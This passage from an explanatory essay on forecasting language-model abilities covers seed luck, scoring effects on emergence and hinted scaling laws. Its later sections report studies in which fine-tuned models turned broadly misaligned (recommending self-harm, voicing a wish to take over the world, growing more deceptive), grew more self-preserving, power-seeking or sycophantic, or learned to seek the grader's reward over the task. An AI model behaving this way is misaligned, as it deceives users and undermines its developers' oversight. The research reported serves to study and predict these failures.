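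Their experiments with an artificial task suggest why luck affects the timing. For each output, a network had to solve an odd-or-even puzzle like those of Michaud and colleagues, so its attention heads had to find the right positions in a string of random bits. With 16 positions, there are 16 ways to choose one, 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight. Networks had the most trouble when about half of the positions mattered, which is when the number of possible choices is largest. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the right positions, the long plateau in the loss disappeared and networks learned the task almost at once. Without this help, networks with different random seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.

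Learning an attention pattern may therefore resemble a search whose length depends on where it starts. Networks with more attention heads did better on the artificial tasks, and *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares heads to lottery tickets, each with its own chance of learning a useful pattern. This would explain why larger models learn sooner and more reliably. This explanation is less certain for the Pythia models, because the larger ones differ from the smaller ones in much more than their number of heads.

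The source of the luck is also uncertain. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the initial parameters. But van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the extra Pythia runs, changed both the initial parameters and how the text was shuffled into batches, so these runs alone can't show which of the two caused the differences.

### Gradual odds and sudden jumps

Ten runs are too few to show how results are distributed. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch, using 200 random seeds at each size for addition and 250 for counting. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. As models grew, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one. The share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right changed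 far more gradually, apart from one abrupt step between two and three layers.

A gradual change in the odds of success can produce a sudden jump in scores. Suppose a successful run scores 90% on some test, a failed run scores 2%, and the probability of success rises steadily with model size.

| Parameters | Probability of success | Average score over many runs | Scores if one run is trained at each size |
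|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 30 million | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 100 million | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| 300 million | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| 1 billion | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| 3 billion | 97% | 87% | 90% |

The last column shows one possible outcome. A developer who saw only that column would conclude that the ability appears suddenly at 300 million parameters. Another developer with the same data and methods might see the jump somewhere else. The probability of a single clean jump is 13% at 100 million parameters, 31% at 300 million and 20% at 1 billion. In another 31% of cases, some larger model fails after a smaller one succeeds, so the curve goes up, down and up again.

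Using the same seed number at every size would not help, because the initial parameters of a small model are not meaningfully related to those of a large one. In the counting experiment, one seed number gave a curve with a sharp jump and another gave a nearly straight line.

Repeating the small runs would help a forecaster in this example a great deal. With one run at each of the three smallest sizes, the chance of seeing no success is 62%, but with ten runs at each it falls below 1%. Even a forecaster who knew every probability exactly, though, could not say how a single 300-million-parameter run would turn out. Its score would have a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, compared with 15 points at 3 billion parameters. Luck of this kind therefore matters most for abilities that a model of a given size learns in some runs but not in others.

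A larger model is not always more likely to succeed. When Zhao and colleagues widened their counting models without adding layers, the average score fell before it rose again. The scores of successful runs kept rising with width, but fewer runs succeeded over part of the range.

Their scrambled copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, show the same pattern, splitting into two groups on MMLU. Most copies scored near zero when MMLU questions made up 5% of the further training, and all of them scored around 25% or better when the share was above 20%. At a 10% share the copies split, but copies of a model three times as large all scored around 25% or better. The distribution of training loss across 80 copies had a single smooth peak, though. Chance differences decided whether a copy could answer in the required format but barely affected its average loss. Because these copies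 started from a trained model, the experiment can't show how often pretraining from scratch would split in this way.

### Peculiar learning times and random ones

Other evidence suggests that luck has little effect on when a model learns something. Wang and colleagues gave examples of tokens whose loss dropped at nearly the same time in three runs. Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different initial parameters and data orders, and tracked the loss on a million tokens of new text. Even odd rises and dips in a token's loss often recurred from run to run. A typical token's loss curve in one run matched its own curve in another run more closely than it matched the curves of 99.93% of the other tokens.

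This comparison is weaker evidence about timing than it may seem, because it measures the distance between whole curves, and a token that is easy to predict will have a low curve in every run no matter when its loss drops. Chang and colleagues also compared runs on separate measures, including when each token was learned, and found correlations between runs of 0.652 to 0.978.

Wang and colleagues tested the order of learning more directly on their artificial arithmetic task. They trained two networks on different mixtures of easy and hard examples and ranked 5,955 examples by when each network learned them. The correlation between the rankings was 0.87, with more scatter among examples learned later. They included only examples whose loss had its main drop within the observed period in both runs, which excluded another 4,045. Some of the excluded examples were probably learned by one network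 and not the other, and these would show the effect of luck most clearly.

A learning time can be peculiar to a token without being random. One can write it as

ln(learning time) = fixed part + luck

where the fixed part belongs to the token or skill and is the same in every run, and the luck differs between runs. If the two are independent, the correlation between runs is

correlation = variance of fixed part / (variance of fixed part + variance of luck)

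Suppose the fixed part typically shifts a skill's arrival earlier or later by a factor of 10, and luck shifts it by a factor of 1.3. The correlation between runs is then 0.99. On a graph of all of training, each skill would seem to arrive at nearly the same time in every run.

Luck of the same size can still determine whether a finished model has an ability. The Pythia models train for 143,000 steps. If runs typically learn a skill at step 30,000, practically all of them will learn it before training ends, even when luck changes the learning time by a factor of 1.3. But if they typically learn it at step 130,000, and the luck is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, 36% of runs will not have learned it when training stops. Some finished models would then pass a test of the skill and others would fail, even though the runs' learning times were highly correlated across all skills.

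The studies also tracked different things. Wang et al. and Chang et al. followed tokens in ordinary text, many of which depend on common patterns, while Baherwani et al. and Zhao et al. chose abilities that they expected to arrive abruptly. Chang et al. found that curves differed more between runs for rarer tokens, and slightly more for tokens with more text before them. Training should also take a long time to find the right attention weights for rare patterns that depend on distant text.

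Sometimes a model lacks an ability because it has learned a different rule, not because it is learning late. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the simpler one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the simpler one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With six layers, most runs applied the correct rule every time and a few never did. The models that failed had learned a rule that fitted the practice questions equally well, so more practice on them would do little to change it. By contrast, every improvement in predicting ordinary tokens lowers the training loss, which may be why different runs agree more closely there.

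### Fixed learning points that small models do not reveal

An ability can be hard to foresee even when chance plays no part in whether a model learns it. Suppose every model with more than 10 billion parameters learns some skill and no smaller model does. Repeating the training would give the same result each time, but a forecaster whose largest model has 1 billion parameters would see only failures. Zhao and colleagues likewise saw only failures on the longer numbers in the smallest models they trained on addition. All 200 runs failed, which makes a success rate above about 1.5% at that size unlikely. But a forecaster could not have told from those runs that some models with three layers, or with two heads in each layer, would succeed.

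Predicting when a model will learn a skill requires knowing what the skill depends on, such as its frequency in the training text and the simpler skills it builds on. Nam and colleagues could forecast single skills because they had designed the puzzles and knew how common each one was. Aoyama and colleagues could forecast induction heads because they had measured when these formed under many training settings. Nobody has comparable information for most abilities that developers care about. Forecasting the loss doesn't require it, because the loss depends only on how many skills the model has learned.

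Even when the timing of an ability seems random from outside the model, it may be partly predictable from changes inside it. If a network had the same small chance of acquiring induction at every step, the slowest of 30 runs would typically take about 120 times as long as the fastest. In Howe's 30 runs, it took only 1.3 times as long. Howe also found that gradual improvement in repeating sequences before the jump did not predict when the jump would come (a rank correlation of −0.03), but the formation of the previous-token head did. Across 80 runs with various settings, the signal Howe used, usually the formation of that head, appeared about 84% of the way to the arrival of induction. Howe turned this into a prediction rule, fixed it in advance and tested it on five new runs with a different learning rate. Induction arrived within the predicted interval in all five.

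## How much of the difficulty comes from the way tasks are scored?

An ability can seem to appear suddenly because the test gives no credit for answers that are almost right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this explains the emergent abilities reported until then. If scoring the same answers differently turned every jump into a smooth curve, single abilities would be harder to forecast than the loss only because they were badly measured.

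### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose the answer to a test question is 20 tokens long, and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
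|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.4 | 67% |

The loss and the number of wrong tokens fall steadily, while the score starts near zero and then rises sharply. Nothing sudden happens inside the model. The score is also easy to calculate from the loss, because −ln(accuracy) is 20 times the loss per token for a 20-token answer. But a small error in the predicted loss leads to a large error in the predicted score. A forecaster who expects an accuracy of 0.96 per token instead of 0.95 will predict a score of 44% instead of 36%.

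The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of a real jump all-or-nothing scoring could explain. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, a hundredfold increase in compute divides the reducible loss by about 2.3. If −ln(accuracy) on GSM8K fell at that rate, a Delphi score of between 0.5% and 2% at 10^21 FLOPs would rise to between 10% and 18% at 10^23. The actual score was 25.9%. All-or-nothing scoring could therefore account for much of the jump, though the formula ignores the possibility that some of the small models' few correct answers were lucky guesses.

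A short test makes the start of the curve look even flatter. A model with a 0.70 chance of getting each token right gets the whole answer right about once in 1,250 attempts. On a test of 500 questions, it would score zero two times out of three. A forecaster who saw that zero could not tell the model from one with no ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the argument by having four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The share of exactly correct answers jumped at the largest sizes when the answer was four or five digits long, but the same answers improved smoothly with model size when the researchers counted how many changes each one needed to be correct. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

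"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two scores: whether the answer exactly matched the target, or whether the model chose the right option. That figure is weak evidence that the scores cause the jumps, because if most BIG-Bench results use those two scores, most jumps would appear under them anyway. It also doesn't show that a different score would remove 92% of the jumps. The researchers could test that only where they had the models' outputs, as with Google's LaMDA models. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

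A smooth line through four model sizes shows that the trend has no visible jump, but not that the trend is predictable. The paper did not test this by using the smaller models to forecast a larger one.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Counting wrong tokens gives partial credit, but it also averages over the tokens in the answer. That average can hide a real jump for the same reason that pretraining loss can. Suppose a model always gets the first 19 of 20 tokens right and always gets the last one wrong, because that token requires a skill it lacks. It gets 95% of tokens right but no whole answers, instead of the 36% in the table. When it learns the skill, the share of correct tokens rises from 95% to 100%, while the share of correct answers rises from 0% to 100%. In this case the all-or-nothing score shows the change more accurately.

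A continuous score that does not average over tokens can distinguish the two cases. Zhao and colleagues still found a split between successful and failed runs when they used such a score. For addition, they used the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. For MMLU, they used the loss on the answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the runs formed a single group (p < 0.001). Among the weakest models, the loss revealed clusters that accuracy had hidden, because accuracy was close to zero in every cluster.

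*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a similar result for checkpoints saved during training. On MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam-style test, accuracy began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The probability of the correct option and the Brier score began to improve at the same level. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them.

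### From the loss to a multiple-choice score

Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, which partial credit doesn't remove. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a test score comes from the same kind of quantity as the loss:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct option, out of everything it could write.
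2. Turn this logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide it by the total probability of all the options offered, to get the correct option's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct option has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

An invented example shows how a model can improve at the first step and do worse at the last:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the correct option | −4.61 | −3.51 |
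| Probability of the correct option | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | 0.005, 0.004, 0.001 | 0.040, 0.006, 0.004 |
| Correct option's share | 50% | 37.5% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model is three times as likely to write the correct answer, but it also assigns a higher probability to one of the wrong answers. A scaling law for the probability of the correct answer alone would not predict the change from right to wrong. To forecast the score, we also need to forecast the probability of each wrong answer.

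Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much each step weakens the link with scale, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they correlated the models' training compute with their results. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log probability of the correct option. The second step doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlations stayed the same. After the third step, only about 40% of questions stayed above 0.75, and the fourth step reduced the correlations further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The Brier score did not restore the link, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. This may be why it smoothed the jumps in LaMDA's results but not those on MMLU and C-Eval.

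The 90% figure is striking because it concerns single questions, with no averaging over a large test. But a high correlation doesn't show that the trend is smooth. A result that jumps once and is otherwise flat still has a correlation of at least 0.75 with log compute, as long as the models are evenly spaced and the jump falls in the middle half of their range. This also holds for right-or-wrong marks, so a question that models learn at some point in this middle half would keep a high correlation even at the fourth step. The low correlations therefore suggest that many marks switch back and forth or hardly change over the range tested, and that rounding a gradual improvement to right or wrong is only part of the problem.

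Even when a multiple-choice score is averaged over many questions, forecasting it requires forecasting how the model spreads probability among the wrong options within each question. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% on every question of a four-option test, and its most probable option counts as its answer. If it always divides the other 60% equally among the wrong options, it scores 100%. If it always puts the 60% on a single wrong option, it scores 0%. The average probabilities of the correct and wrong options are the same in both cases.

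The probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options may be predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that these tend to rise with the probability of the correct option, probably because larger models get better at recognising what kind of answer a question calls for. However, for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has yet shown that one can extrapolate these trends for individual questions.

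### Forecasting in two steps

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects to the idea that better metrics solve the problem, because a smooth substitute for a score is useful only if researchers can convert it back into the score. People usually care about the all-or-nothing result since, for example, a program with one wrong token may not run. Researchers may also find the smooth measure only after an ability has surprised them.

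The Delphi team's two-step forecast of the GSM8K score tries to solve the conversion problem. Marin's *About Delphi* describes the same procedure for MMLU and HumanEval. In the version that van Adrichem and colleagues reconstructed for GSM8K, with the loss on correct solutions in bits per byte of text, the two steps are

bits per byte = E + A / FLOPs^α

accuracy = σ(b₁ × bits per byte + b₀)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Small models are enough to fit the first formula, since their loss on the solutions improves long before their scores do. They can't determine the second, because they have almost no correct answers to relate to the loss. This is why the forecast failed with small Delphi models alone, and why the Marin team needed stronger models from outside.

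Loss on correct solutions can also rank models wrongly. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models from various families, all scoring below 1% on AIME, and established their true order with thousands of attempts per problem. Ranking the models by their loss on correct solutions agreed only weakly with that order (0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For seven models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the agreement was −0.05. A model can assign high probability to the wording of a solution without being able to produce one. Other researchers have tried more detailed signals than an average loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) combines several statistics of a model's token predictions, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the losses on individual tokens.

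Once models get a fair number of questions right, forecasters may not need a substitute at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to compute, with the formula

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

where C is compute, and A and α are constants for each test. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The formula has the same shape as the 20-token example, in which −ln(accuracy) is proportional to the loss. They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve tests, the average miss was 2.0 percentage points. For GSM8K it was 5.6. They found this more accurate than two-step forecasts, in which errors from the first step carry over into the second.

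All twelve tests mark answers as right or wrong, so this kind of scoring does not in itself prevent a good forecast. But Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. That rule would exclude all the Delphi models below 10^22 FLOPs from a GSM8K forecast. Krajewski and colleagues also extrapolated over a much shorter range than the thousandfold increase from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOPs.

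Giving weak models many attempts at each problem is one way to get useful scores from them. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested the Pythia models on 128 GSM8K problems with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Forecasts from compute were reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. The relation between the probability a model assigns to correct solutions and its success rate was much more stable, with constants that hardly changed over a 100,000-fold range of compute. This is encouraging for the second step of a two-step forecast, but the resulting predictions were about as accurate as those from compute, and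 a forecaster would still have to predict that probability for a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem and colleagues keep the original test and its right-or-wrong marks, but make the problems easier until small models can solve some of them. They then work out how larger models would do without help. A hint level H sets the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original test. They tried three kinds of hint:

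- **Truncation** gives the model the first part of a worked solution. At H = 0.3, it sees the first 30%.
- **Masking** gives it the whole solution with some words hidden at random. At H = 0.3, it sees 30% of the words.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to the model's own.

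For example, suppose the next token should be "6". The small model gives "6" a logit of 1 and "8" a logit of 2, so if these are the only candidates, it writes "6" 27% of the time. The teacher's logits are 4 and 1. With H = 0.5, adding half of each teacher logit gives 3 and 2.5, and the small model's chance of writing "6" rises to 62%. A somewhat better small model would benefit more from the same hint, so the hinted scores can separate models that all fail without help.

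The separation begins at modest scales. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K. Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fitted a single formula to all models and hint levels:

accuracy = max(floor, low + (high − low) × σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃))

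Here C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, or of the number of parameters where models are compared by size. "Low" and "high" are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, and the lower limit allows the score to stay flat until an ability becomes visible. One unit of hint has the same effect on the score as b₂/b₁ units of C. Entering a larger model's compute and setting H to zero gives a forecast of its score on the original test.

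In the simplest version, the floor and lower limit are 0 and the upper limit is 1. Suppose that with H = 0.5, a model trained with 10^19 FLOPs scores 12% and one trained with 10^20 scores 27%. Their log-odds are −2 and −1, so b₁ is 1. If the second model scores 95% with H = 1, its log-odds have risen by 4 for half a unit of hint, so b₂ is 8. Without hints, the second model should have log-odds of −5, a score of 0.7%, and a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs should have log-odds of −2, a score of 12%. Hints help because the slope then comes from scores that one can measure well. A one-point error in a score of 27% changes the log-odds by about 0.05, whereas an error that turns 1% into 2% changes them by 0.70.

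On GSM8K, logit mixing with Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOPs predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points, while the plain sigmoid's prediction was 13 points too low. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which was given the correct solution. With only the three smallest models, the plain sigmoid predicted too high a score; an unreliable slope can produce either error.

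Truncation and masking need no teacher, so van Adrichem and colleagues could use them on more model families. They averaged the two forecasts, and the average was more accurate than the plain sigmoid for the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons. When forecasting the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's AIME score from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the average was off by 3 points and the sigmoid by 88. Over all the families and tests they examined, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Some of the average's accuracy comes from errors that happen to cancel. On Delphi, when the target had more than ten times the compute of the fitted models, masking alone predicted substantially too low and truncation too high.

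Making a test easier with hints improves forecasts only if the hints leave part of the work to the model. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the correct answer with probability H and otherwise let them answer as usual. All models that score zero without help then have identical hinted scores. The researchers proved that such a hint can't improve on the best forecast from the original scores, because it adds no information about the models.

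This requirement also limits the method. Below 10^22 FLOPs, Delphi models scored at most 12% under truncation, even when given the entire worked solution except the final answer. Logit mixing helps weak models more, but the teacher must split text into the same tokens as the models it helps. For many model families, the only suitable teacher is a larger model from the same family. When van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones with the same hint, because their own logits favoured particular tokens less strongly and the teacher's logits overrode them more easily.

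All three kinds of hint also depend on someone having solved the problems. GSM8K comes with worked solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 write the solutions. Those three models are far stronger than the ones whose scores the team was forecasting. A developer training the world's strongest model could use human solutions, but would have none for problems that nobody has solved.

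### The share of the gap that better measurement closes

The relative miss, which divides the error by the change to be forecast, allows a rough comparison with the loss:

| Forecast for Delphi | Miss | Relative miss |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, plain sigmoid, models up to 10^20 FLOPs | 13 points | 51% to 54% |
| GSM8K, two steps, small Delphi models only | 16 to 24 points | 63% to 100% |
| GSM8K, logit mixing, models up to 10^20 FLOPs | 3 points | 12% to 13% |
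| GSM8K, logit mixing, one seed per budget, average over nine sets of fitted models | 10.2 points | 40% to 43% |
| Loss, average of seven runs | 0.018 nats | 8% (assumed change in loss) |

By this measure, hints closed about nine tenths of the gap between the plain forecast of the GSM8K score and the forecast of the loss. This result covers only one test and one large model, whose score was already public when van Adrichem and colleagues did their work. Across all the model families and tests they studied, hints removed about four fifths of the median error.

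Much of the improvement on Delphi also depended on repeated training. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the scores of three seeds at each budget below 10^23 FLOPs. Over nine sets of fitted models, the average error was 3.3 points with this averaging and 10.2 with one seed per budget. With one seed, hints closed only about a quarter of the gap. The Marin team forecast loss from ordinary small runs, without this averaging. Even with good hints, then, a single ability seems to vary more from run to run than loss does, at least in small models.

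Developers can't use hints to predict whether a particular large run will produce an ability that appears in some runs but not others. To use hints, they must also choose the ability, write a test for it and collect solutions before training the model. Better scoring has so far not made it any easier to forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test, such as the one that surprised Ganguli and colleagues.

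## Does the argument also apply to how deployed models behave?

After pretraining comes post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and keep to a certain manner. They usually combine fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Ganguli and colleagues listed models' outputs among the things that are hard to predict. If outputs were hard to predict only because they aren't averaged, developers could solve the problem by measuring behaviour over many prompts.

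Developers already report average rates of behaviour. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, says that its model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over kinds of harm and turns of conversation. A refusal rate of 90% on 100,000 independent prompts has a standard error of less than 0.1 percentage points. That is a very precise measurement of one finished model, but it doesn't show what the next version's rate will be.

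Suppose that post-training decisions, such as how heavily the grader penalises needless refusals, typically move the rate by 5 points from one version to the next. Each decision affects the answers to all the prompts, so the variation is shared and, by the formula for correlated items, adding prompts doesn't reduce it. A correlation of 0.028 between prompts is enough to produce a 5-point standard deviation. The average over 100,000 prompts would then vary between versions about as much as an average over 36 independent prompts.

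*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example of shared variation. Zhong let a 2-billion-parameter model choose the reward for its own answers during RL, and repeated the training with 60 seeds. All the runs used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. One run claimed human-like feelings, another talked like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Within a run, answers to different questions were largely consistent. Testing a run on more questions would therefore measure its persona more precisely, but wouldn't help predict the persona of the next run. This was a toy project, and a model that rewards itself probably amplifies small chance differences that an outside grader would correct.

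### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow change in training can shift a model's answers on almost any subject. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers (ones that go against what its developers and users want) to questions unrelated to code. Models with this problem, which researchers call emergent misalignment, may recommend self-harm or express a wish to take over the world.

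*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets of wrong answers caused more misalignment than the insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which few people would have predicted.

A later replication, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), shows how widely the change spreads across prompts. The researchers tested models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice, using 168 prompts from other fields and eight answers per prompt. The misalignment rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively. For the medical model, the standard error is between 1.2 and 3.4 percentage points, depending on how similar the eight answers to each prompt are. The researchers also took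 50 pairs of fixed answers, one aligned and one misaligned. Fine-tuning made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one in all 50 pairs for the medical and financial models, and in 49 for the sports model. Some of this agreement is expected, because the researchers selected the pairs from the medical model's outputs. In a separate set of ten pairs, the misaligned answer became relatively more likely in nine for each model.

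These rates are easy to measure once the model exists, but it is hard to predict which models will be affected. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports results for 12 open models fine-tuned on either secure or insecure code, nearly all with two seeds. The table shows six of them. A positive number means the version trained on insecure code had a lower alignment score.

| Model | Parameters | Difference, first seed | Difference, second seed |
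|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Of the 11 models with two seeds, two showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds and three with only one. None of the four models with 20 billion parameters or fewer showed it, so a forecaster who had tested only those would have expected no effect in DeepSeek-V3.1. But size alone doesn't determine whether a model shows the effect. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant effect, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which combined eight open models with 13 sets of training data, found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility.

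The training data matter at least as much. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models on the same three kinds of bad advice, but mixed in ordinary chat data. Only one of the six combinations, Qwen3-8B with risky financial advice, still produced significant misalignment (18% ± 8 points). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that even seemingly minor properties of the training examples had large effects. At first, a few good examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a superficial difference in the data without changing its meaning, the model could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Internal signals, such as the size of the parameter updates, did not reliably predict when the model's behaviour would change.

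These cases may not all share a single internal cause that developers could watch for. Earlier work had identified a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers could use to increase or reduce misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested whether such a direction carries over between datasets. A model trained on bad medical advice became less misaligned when the researchers removed its own direction, but more misaligned when they removed the one they had found in a version trained on insecure code.

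*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that a single average rate captures the overall size of the change reasonably well, but depends on the judge, cut-off and prompts, and can obscure which behaviours changed. Deception increased most consistently across models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict the model's alignment score on each test question after narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity on that question beforehand.

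### Predicting the side effects of training

Emergent misalignment may be a dramatic case of something ordinary. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed three models towards each of 24 traits in turn, such as cooperation, power-seeking and certainty, and measured the effect on the other 23. They used up to four methods per model, including instructions, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and RL.

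Fine-tuning typically changed other traits about a quarter as much as the intended one. In all three models, fine-tuning for cooperation made the model comply with harmful requests more often, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience strengthened its tendency towards self-preservation. When Hunter and colleagues analysed 19 of the traits together, three underlying factors accounted for about half of the variance. One of them linked narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy. An average over many traits would therefore still vary a great deal depending on how a model was trained.

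They then tried to predict the side effects of fine-tuning in several ways. The table gives the rank correlation between prediction and result.

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of fine-tuning the same model for other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 from a description of the experiment | up to 0.35 |
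| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |

The three best predictors all use measurements of closely related changes. Reasoning about what ought to happen worked much less well. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a public contest on the same kind of data. The best entry scored 0.36 out of a possible maximum of about 0.85, or 0.28 if its blank answers counted as predictions of no change. Hunter and colleagues used one seed for each combination, so nobody knows how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

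The third row of the table shows that many side effects have little to do with the intended trait. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to move back towards its behaviour before post-training, whichever trait the researchers were aiming for. A change shared across traits in this way is fairly predictable, so it need not make a forecast inaccurate.

The side effects that depend on the intended trait are harder to predict, probably because the training examples fit more than one rule. Some of Zhao and colleagues' models learned the wrong rule for forming questions for the same reason. A set of 50 answers about cooperation doesn't specify how a model should respond to most other requests, and small details can determine which behaviour it adopts.

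### Varied training and general strategies

Recent theory suggests that more varied training reduces the effect of a quirk only if the quirk is useful in just one kind of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to do whatever the grader rewards, whether or not that is what the task was meant to achieve.

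The basic idea resembles natural selection. Suppose a share q of a model's answers shows some trait. In a simplified version of RL, one small training step changes that share by

change in q ≈ s × q(1 − q) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where s is the size of the step. The trait need not cause the higher reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In an artificial example, the researchers rewarded only the quality of an action, but a trait that happened to go with quality became more common too. When the trait went with poor quality, it became rarer. If no action shows a trait at all, this kind of selection can't make it more common.

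An invented example shows why variety matters. Suppose a model at the start of RL uses two strategies that earn the same extra reward. In 1% of its answers it uses a trick that works only in its current environment, and in 0.01% it uses a general strategy that works in every environment. Over the whole run, the training pressure is enough to multiply a rewarded strategy's odds relative to ordinary answers by e^12, or about 160,000.

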